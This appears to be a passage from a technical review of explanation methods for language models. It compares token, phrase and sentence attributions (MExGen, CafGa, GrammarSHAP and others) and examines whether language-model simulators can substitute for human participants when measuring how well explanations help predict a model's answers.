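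People's opinions about which explanations help them are a poor guide, though they are easier to collect than test results. Hase and Bansal found that students' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in counterfactual simulation. The combined explanation was among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve predictions for either kind of data. The same caution applies to people's preferences for custom groupings, discussed under "Starting coarse and adding detail where it matters".

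## Starting coarse and adding detail where it matters

A sentence score shows that something in the sentence matters to the answer, but not which word, so it does little to help a simulator predict what happens when someone changes a single word.

Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give an example in *CafGa*, a paper named after their tool for explaining language models. GPT-4o-mini reads about a hundred words on a restaurant and a customer, then answers whether it would recommend the restaurant. The third sentence says that the chef specialises in steak tartare, a raw beef dish, and calls it the restaurant's "signature and only dish". The sixth says that the customer loves steak but won't eat raw meat. Other sentences suggest a "yes", because they say that the restaurant suits meat lovers and that the customer's favourite food is beef. GPT-4o-mini correctly answers "no".

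When the user scored whole sentences, these two came out on top. But two quite different models could produce that result. Suppose one model answers "no" whenever the restaurant serves tartare and the customer avoids raw meat. The other answers "no" only if tartare is also the only dish. Shapley values split each joint effect equally, so the scores are:

| Unit | Model that ignores the rest of the menu | Model that checks the rest of the menu |
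|---|---|---|
| Sentence about the dish | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sentence about the customer's taste | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "steak tartare" | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| "only dish" | 0 | 1/3 |
| "raw meat" | 1/2 | 1/3 |

When "best dish" replaces "only dish", the first model still answers "no", but the second switches to "yes". A simulator can tell the two models apart from the phrase scores but not from the sentence scores.

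The user in the example wanted to know whether GPT-4o-mini's answer took into account that the restaurant serves nothing else, so they split the sentences into phrases. "Specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" both got high scores, and the explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues conclude that the model had followed the correct reasoning.

The rise in fidelity is weaker support for this than it looks. CafGa removes units in order of score, highest first, plots the change in the answer against the percentage of words removed, and measures the area under the curve. If the answer flips when the first unit is removed and never flips back, the area is one minus that unit's share of the text. By our count the text has 104 words, so the area would be 0.78 if the first unit is the 23-word sentence about tartare, and 0.96 if it is one of the four-word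 phrases. Those are almost exactly the published scores. The rise may therefore mean only that four words were enough to flip the answer, which is useful to know but would happen in any text with a few decisive words. The rise also doesn't show whether "only" or "signature" mattered. Changing "only" and running the model again would answer that.

### Splitting only the highest-scoring units

Scoring every phrase or word in a long text takes many runs of the target model. MExGen, the method that Hong and Roth used to find the top sentences and tokens, saves runs by looking for detail only where the coarse scores are high. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. It works as follows:

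1. Divide the text into large units, such as paragraphs or sentences.
2. Remove units, run the target model on what remains, and score each unit by how much its absence changes the answer.
3. Select the units with the highest scores.
4. Split those units into phrases or words and leave the others whole.
5. Score the resulting mixture of large and small units in the same way, and repeat if the user wants more detail.

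Step 2 needs a number for how much the answer has changed, even when the answer is a paragraph of text. If the target model reveals its probabilities, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original answer,

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x),

where x is the shortened text and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. If the model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar the new answer is to the original one.

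There are three methods for removing units. Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time. C-LIME, a version of LIME, removes at most two or three units at once and uses about five or ten runs per unit, whereas LIME by default uses thousands in total. L-SHAP estimates Shapley values but removes only units close to the one it is scoring.

For step 3, MExGen rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest +1:

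ψ = 2 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest) − 1.

The method splits a unit if ψ reaches a threshold and the unit is among the top k. To explain summaries by DistilBART, Monteiro Paes and colleagues set k to 3 and the threshold to about 1/3. To explain answers to questions about a short passage, they split only the top sentence.

In the film review, the target's answer is "negative", so a sentence scores above zero if it supports that answer:

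| Sentence | Score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | −0.26 | −1.00 |
| Plot | +0.72 | +1.00 |
| Music | +0.06 | −0.35 |
| Watch | +0.33 | +0.20 |

Under either setting, MExGen would split only the sentence about the plot.

Scoring the restaurant text's seven sentences with leave-one-out takes seven runs. Splitting the tartare sentence into its 23 words leaves 29 units to score, including the other six sentences, which brings the total to 36 runs. Scoring every word in the text would take 104. In a long text with twenty words to a sentence, the saving approaches 90%, because two rounds over the sentences take about a tenth as many runs as one round over the words.

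### What the automated tests and the readers found

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a method in the standard SHAP software that joins pieces of text two at a time into a tree and gives every token in a piece the same score. Both methods used about the same number of runs. The test removed the units with the highest score per token until a fifth of the text was gone, then measured how much the output had changed. XSUM and CNN/DM are collections of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD is a collection of questions about passages. Higher numbers are better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable.

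| Data | Target model | MExGen, C-LIME | MExGen, leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DM | DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DM | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | **33.2** |
| CNN/DM | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
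| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen did better in seven of the eight cases, and leave-one-out, the simplest version, did nearly as well as C-LIME. MExGen also did better than asking a model to rank the same units itself. For Granite-3.3-8B on XSUM, C-LIME scored 18.9 and the model's own ranking 9.5. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/DM, the scores were much closer, at 14.1 and 13.5.

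These results support MExGen as a whole, but they don't show how much the splitting contributes, because neither set of published scores includes MExGen with whole sentences only. Splitting would probably raise the scores, since methods do better on this test if they can remove a few decisive words without the rest of their sentence.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company, showing them news articles, DistilBART's summaries and coloured highlights. Asked which of two methods better explained how the model had produced the summary, participants showed no significant preference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP (p = 0.57), although C-LIME had scored 13.6 to PartitionSHAP's 9.4 on the automated test with the same model and data. They did prefer C-LIME to L-SHAP, which had scored about the same on that test.

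The survey also showed participants two versions of the same article, one with whole sentences coloured and one with the top sentences split into coloured phrases. They chose the split version 56.2% of the time, which was not significantly more than half. With two choices from each of the 88 people, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. Participants didn't have to predict what DistilBART would write, so even a clear preference would be weak evidence about simulation.

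### Important words in low-scoring sentences

MExGen never splits a unit that scores low in the first round, as Boyle and colleagues point out. The film review shows how easily this can matter. "Asleep" has the third-strongest score of any word in the review, but its sentence reaches only +0.20 on the rescaled measure, so MExGen would leave the sentence whole and never score "asleep" separately. It also wouldn't separately score "not" and "bad", whose effects cancel within the sentence about the music. The explanation would then not help a simulator predict the answer after someone deleted "not".

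Sentences that oppose the answer have the same problem. The harbour sentence pushes the model towards "positive" more strongly than the music sentence pushes it in either direction, but the rescaling ranks the harbour sentence last. It might well help a simulator to know which words in that sentence would tip the answer to "positive" if the rest of the review were milder. Selecting units by the absolute value of their scores would fix this problem, but not the cancelling.

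Repetition can also give an important sentence a low score. Suppose another sentence in the restaurant text also said that the kitchen serves nothing but tartare. Removing only one of them would leave the answer at "no", so leave-one-out would give both a score near zero, and MExGen might split neither. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split for all their larger target models. C-LIME can avoid this problem in some cases because it sometimes removes two sentences together.

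Mixing unit sizes also makes the final list harder to read. After MExGen splits the plot sentence, its score of 0.72 is spread over several phrases, with 0.36 for "the jokes fall flat" and 0.25 for "the plot wanders". The unsplit sentence about the watch, at 0.33, now ranks above "the plot wanders", even though it scored far below the whole plot sentence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this in their automated test by dividing each score by the number of tokens in the unit. A reader who sees only the scores would need to make the same correction.

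### Where to cut the text

The simplest choice is to use whole sentences throughout. They are easy to identify and a reader can understand them on their own, but scoring them thoroughly can still take a lot of computation. When Rezaee and colleagues adapted LIME to prompts of 15 to 24 sentences, they stopped at 1,000 shortened copies of each prompt, although even 15 sentences have 32,768 subsets.

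Explanation methods can use grammar to split text into smaller units that still make sense. MExGen finds phrases of up to ten words by following which words depend on which. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) builds the whole hierarchy from grammar. A parser groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, up to the full sentence. GrammarSHAP then scores the groups at each level as single units. This took 183 seconds per text on a laptop, compared with 2 seconds for PartitionSHAP and 3,554 for a method that scores every word and adds up the results.

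In Mosca and colleagues' examples, GrammarSHAP picks out both positive and negative phrases in a mixed review, while PartitionSHAP is too coarse to separate them. They judged this by looking at the examples and did not measure fidelity or how well the explanations help predict the model's answers. GrammarSHAP also groups words by grammar, and the target model may not process a grammatical phrase as a unit.

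Another approach uses the target model's behaviour to choose where to split the text. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, start with the whole text and repeatedly split it where the two parts interact least, that is, where the effect of one part depends least on the other. This should keep "not" and "bad" together until late, because "not" changes the effect of "bad". The method works only for classifiers, and Boyle and colleagues say it struggles with long texts.

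According to *PE* (2024), it also ignores interactions between words that are not adjacent. That would be a problem for the restaurant text, where "steak tartare" and "raw meat" matter only in combination but are three sentences apart. A later method removes this restriction but is slow.

### Letting the user draw the groups

CafGa lets users start from words, sentences or paragraphs and then mark any phrase as a separate unit. It scores each unit directly. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also lets users define their own units, such as the instruction and each worked example in a prompt, but it scores each unit by adding up the scores of its tokens.

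Boyle and colleagues tested CafGa by having ten people use it to explain a language model's answers in five kinds of task, including questions about a passage, restaurant and shop reviews, and questions that require combining several facts. Six of the ten had experience with machine learning, and the rest were novices. Four experts then compared these explanations with ones from MExGen and PartitionSHAP for the same answers. From each set of three, they chose the explanation they found most informative about the model's decision logic and correctness.

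| Task | Made by people | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Finding errors in a prompt | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Combining several facts | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Long articles | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| All tasks | 64% | 28% | 8% |

Human groupings did best when the answer depended on several facts. Boyle and colleagues suggest that people could separate the clauses stating each fact, while the automatic methods cut the text in places that made no sense to a reader.

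This measures which explanations four people preferred, not how well they could predict the model. Four experts with ten sets each would make 40 choices, but the published percentages are consistent with 36, split 23, 10 and 3. That is only six to eight choices per task. As with the ratings Hase and Bansal collected, the explanations the experts preferred may not have been the most useful for simulation.

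The explanations also differed in more than their groupings. CafGa uses KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that fits a regression, while MExGen and PartitionSHAP use other algorithms. CafGa also shows its users a fidelity curve, so they can notice a poor grouping and try again. People also tend to separate the words they already believe are important. In the restaurant example, the user isolated the phrases that a sensible person would rely on. If GPT-4o-mini's answer had depended on some odd word elsewhere in the same sentence, such as "France", this grouping might not have revealed it.

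Drawing good groups takes some skill. On a scale from 1 to 7, novices rated CafGa 3.0 for ease of use and 3.5 for ease of learning, while experienced users rated it 5.0 and 5.2. Boyle and colleagues attribute the novices' lower ratings to unfamiliar concepts. Yet novices rated it 6.3 for helping them understand the model, slightly above the 5.8 from experienced users. There were only four novices, so one person's rating can move their average by more than a point.

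### Which questions call for which units

Fine units should help most when the simulator has to predict the effect of a small edit, such as deleting "not" or replacing "only". They should also help when one sentence contains reasons on both sides. These expectations rest on the argument above about two imaginary models. The measurements that support them are of fidelity, which often improves with shorter units because fewer neutral words are included with the decisive ones.

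Coarse units suit questions about whole facts, such as what the target would answer if a sentence were missing, or how it would answer a different question about the same passage. Only the second use is supported by a measurement, which is subject to the doubts already described. Hong and Roth found that the top sentence helped GPT-5-mini predict the target's answers more than the top token did, and more than the two together. None of their follow-up questions depended on an edited word. Starting with coarse units also takes fewer runs when the text is long.

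A fairer test of added detail would edit one word in the top sentence, show simulators both the original and edited versions, and ask them to predict the target's new answer. Some simulators would be told only that the sentence mattered, while others would also be told which phrase in it mattered. Half of the edits should change words that the target ignores. Otherwise, a simulator could do well by assuming that every edit flips the answer, and the phrase scores couldn't improve its predictions.

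## Whether a model simulator can stand in for a person

Most of the evidence on levels of granularity comes from model simulators. Even if sentences help GPT-5-mini more than tokens do, they may not help a human reader more. That depends on why the simulator scored as it did.

A simulator's score reflects both the information in the explanation and how the simulator uses it. A person given all eighty token scores for the film review may stop reading after the tenth, while a language model may read them all but ignore them and predict from the review alone.

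Differences between people and model simulators are a bigger problem for comparing levels of granularity than for comparing attribution methods. Switching from tokens to sentences may only change how easy the same content is to use, whereas switching from SHAP to LIME changes the content itself. People and models are most likely to differ in how easily they can use an explanation.

### Evidence that models predict as people do

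In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace people who read a target model's written explanations. Human participants saw a question, the target's answer and explanation, and a new question, then decided which answer to the new question the explanation implied, if any. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3 did the same. The questions came from two datasets. StrategyQA questions require several steps of factual reasoning, such as working out whether a monkey would outlive a human on average. SHP questions require judging which of two replies to a post people prefer.

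The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. When two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.5 means agreement on 75% of items.

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-4 | A person and GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| SHP | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. On SHP, that standard was easy to meet because people often disagreed. Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4 as the simulator for SHP but kept people for StrategyQA.

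These results are for a 2023 model and written explanations, which can directly imply an answer. For example, "All birds can fly" implies that the target will answer that penguins can fly. A score of −0.30 for "flat" is a less definite guide to how the target will answer on an edited review, so people and models could more easily interpret it differently.

Two simulators can also agree on most items and still show different simulatability gains. When they disagree about a yes-or-no answer, exactly one of them is right, so if they agree on 75% of items, their accuracies can differ by up to 25 points and their gains by up to 50. The actual difference will usually be much smaller, but the advantage of one level of granularity over another is typically much smaller too.

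*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people and GPT-4 predicted the probability that two small language models would answer "yes" to questions on topics such as hiring decisions and harmful requests. The simulator read ten similar questions with the target model's answers and explanations, then a new question without an explanation. Two of the four kinds of explanation listed the 25 tokens with the highest attribution scores. On average, none of the four improved GPT-4's predictions.

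Mills and colleagues checked that GPT-4 could use a good explanation by replacing the target with a formula that weighted each of five phrases in the question. They measured error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the target's. The error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a rough description of which phrases mattered, and 0.16 with the formula's weights and the scores of the phrases it had seen.

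GPT-4 did better with more detail, but people may not. In the apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who saw a formula with eight weights predicted worse than those who saw no formula. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but together the results suggest that more detail could improve a model's predictions and worsen a person's.

Ten people also worked through 1,848 of the prompts, covering five topics and one of the targets. Over all five topics, no explanation clearly helped them either, which Mills and colleagues take as support for using GPT-4. But people and GPT-4 could easily both show no clear effect even if they would rank useful explanations differently.

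On hiring decisions, however, token attributions and written rationales helped people but not GPT-4. This was GPT-4's easiest topic for that target, and its error without explanations was only 0.02, so there was almost no room for improvement. A researcher with only GPT-4's results would have dismissed token attributions that people could use. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on nearly every topic, and Mills and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is more likely to show no benefit from a useful explanation than to show a benefit from a useless one.

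### Large differences carry over better than small ones

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, whose lead author is a different Chen, trained a separate simulator on each kind of explanation and compared its accuracy with people's. The human results for forward simulation came from Hase and Bansal. For a second task, the paper ran its own experiment, in which 20 people worked with each kind of explanation to judge whether the target's output would rise if one feature of the input increased. GAM is a type of model that adds up one curve per feature, so the curves serve as the explanation. The simulators in the table had 1,000 training examples.

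| Task | Explanation | Trained simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| Forward simulation | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| Forward simulation | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of an increase | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Effect of an increase | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Effect of an increase | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Effect of an increase | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

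The trained simulators did far better than people, but both did best with LIME. In a third task, detecting whether someone had filled in missing training data badly, the large differences between explanations also ran in the same direction for both. The simulator's accuracy was 100% with SHAP and GAM and 76% with LIME, while people's was about 66% with SHAP and GAM and 48% with LIME.

Small differences carried over to people less well. In the second task, the simulator did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. The difference for people could be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues warn that small gaps between simulators may not hold for people.

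None of these tasks compared units of text, and a trained simulator could mislead researchers about which unit helps people most. With enough training, it approaches an ideal simulator, which predicts at least as well from a complete set of token scores as from sentence scores made by adding them up. It could therefore rank token scores equal to or above sentence scores even if every human reader predicted better with sentence scores.

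Prompted simulators can overstate how much an explanation helps people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth gave people and language models a target model's own written explanations and asked both to predict its answers to altered StrategyQA questions. The explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about seven more correct answers over the 350 questions in the human study. Averaged over three target models, they raised a weaker simulator's accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points and a stronger one's by 15 to 16. The model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

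Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The model simulators could leave questions unanswered, which would explain why the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions without explanations. An explanation could raise the score just by making the simulator guess more often, whereas people had to guess every time. The people also saw only GPT-4's explanations.

The two model simulators also differed in which test questions explanations helped with most. For the weaker one, these were questions that replaced a key term with a synonym or a broader term. For the stronger one, they included questions with a changed quantifier, such as "some" in place of "all". The choice of simulator could therefore also affect which level of explanation helps most.

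### Solving the task instead of using the explanation

A language model can often solve the target model's task itself, which is enough to predict most of the target's answers if the target is usually right.

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *ConSim* with explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers describe with a few typical words. The simulator read examples of the target's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted the target's answers to new texts. With real class names such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy as the simulator. Explanations clearly helped when labels such as "Class_0" replaced the names.

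The methods for finding concepts ranked in nearly the same order with GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models as simulators. But language models may share the same shortcuts, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

In September 2026 Poché and a partly different team published *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, which extends the experiment to word attributions and written rationales. The targets were six text classifiers that did tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news and guessing a person's profession from a biography. In each round, a simulator learned from 20 examples and predicted the target's answers on 20 others. The target was right on about half of the texts. Simulators saw explanations only for the examples they learned from. The experiment presented concepts in three ways, and the table shows which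 explanations made a statistically significant difference.

| Simulator | Concepts | Word attributions | Written rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Helped in all three formats | Helped | No clear effect |
| Gemma-4-12B | Helped in two of three | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Phi-4 | Helped in all three | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hurt in two of three | Hurt | Hurt |

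Concepts usually added only one to three points for the first three simulators, and attributions added less. Ten attribution methods did about equally well with Qwen, and no two differed significantly. Explanations made Llama's predictions worse, and Llama also matched the target's answers less often than the other simulators did. The paper suggests that Llama may simply be less capable, but a researcher who had used only Llama would have concluded that explanations hurt prediction.

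The simulators could do well without any explanations. Given only the task description and the class names, with no examples of the target's answers, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Because the target was wrong on half of the texts, a simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 0.5. If it is right about every text the target got right, and matches a share e of the target's mistakes, its score is

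0.5 + 0.5e,

so a score of 0.7 means matching at least 40% of the mistakes. The simulators must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the target, perhaps because the same ambiguous texts misled both. Balancing the test items as Hase and Bansal did makes it useless to know the correct label, but it doesn't stop a simulator from predicting mistakes that it would make itself.

Given only the class names, the simulators correctly labeled more than 90% of one set of film reviews. Across all the formats, their predictions matched the target's on only 45–53% of these reviews. They were classifying the reviews rather than predicting the target's answers, and they missed most of its mistakes.

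Explanations changed few predictions. Any two prompt formats, including the one with only class names, led to the same prediction for 77–90% of texts on average. The content of the explanations also mattered little. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both scored 0.712, although one described a concept relevant to dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and the other listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs against "dentist".

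Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when they differed from its own, generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator was less able to find the answer without an explanation.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* presents the shortcut as a hypothesis. The explanations may have contained little useful information, or the simulators may have failed to use it. The simulators had at most about 15 billion parameters and did no reasoning before answering, so larger models might behave differently. The study had no human participants.

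### When the explanation reveals the label

Hiding the class names removes one shortcut but creates another, because the simulator must then infer what a label like "Class_0" means, and an explanation can help by revealing it.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests this with a deliberately empty explanation that only names the class. If the target answers "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon". With real class names, this explanation was no better than none, with an average difference of 0.002. With hidden names, it scored 2.2 points above the best other concept explanation and 13.8 above no explanation. These averages include a format with no learning examples, where a simulator without explanations can only guess what the labels mean.

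The winning explanation contains nothing about how the target model reaches its answers. An explanation can therefore rank first under hidden labels just by revealing which class each label stands for. Replacing the class names inside explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because "scalpel" or "operating theatre" would reveal "surgeon" almost as easily.

### What can go wrong when comparing levels

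These shortcuts can distort a comparison of levels in two ways. First, they can make the levels look equal. If a simulator predicts from the text without using the explanation, tokens and sentences will both give a gain near zero. A person might also gain little from a list of tokens, because of limited memory, but gain more from sentences. Grouping the tokens would help that person but not the simulator. To detect a difference between levels with the simulator, the test needs items that the simulator can't solve from the text alone.

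Researchers can check whether a prompted simulator is ignoring explanations by counting how many of its predictions change when they add one. If hardly any change at either level of granularity, the comparison provides little evidence about which level is better. Researchers can also train a simulator on the same explanations. If the explanations improve the trained simulator's predictions but not the prompted one's, they contain useful information that the prompted simulator isn't using.

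The shortcuts can also favour coarse units. Suppose the labels for film reviews are "Class_0" and "Class_1", and the simulator sees the explanations without the full reviews. The word "asleep" could come from a positive review of a film about a sleeping child, but the sentence "By the end I was looking at my watch, and the man beside me had been asleep for an hour" almost certainly shows that its class is the negative one. The sentence would help the simulator more than the word, even if the target model had relied on single words. Sentences can also reveal answers when the labels are visible, as may have happened with GPT-5-mini if it could not read the passages.

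The control that names the class could help here. Researchers would hide the labels and give the simulator a token, a sentence or just the class name. If the class name did as well as the sentence, the sentence's advantage over the token might come entirely from revealing the label. If the sentence did clearly better than the class name, it must have added other information, though that could still be about the text rather than the target.

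No published study appears to have given the same explanations at several levels to both people and a model simulator. In June 2026, Hong and Roth used only models to compare sentences with tokens, and the people in Zafar and colleagues' experiment didn't have to predict the classifier's answers. So there is no direct evidence on whether people and models rank the levels in the same order.

Testing a large difference on people would not take very many predictions. Detecting an 11-point advantage, the smallest that sentences had over tokens with GPT-5-mini, would take about 300 independent predictions per level, compared with about 2,300 for a four-point advantage. A model simulator is therefore most tempting as a substitute for people when the differences are small, but small differences are also the least likely to carry over to people.
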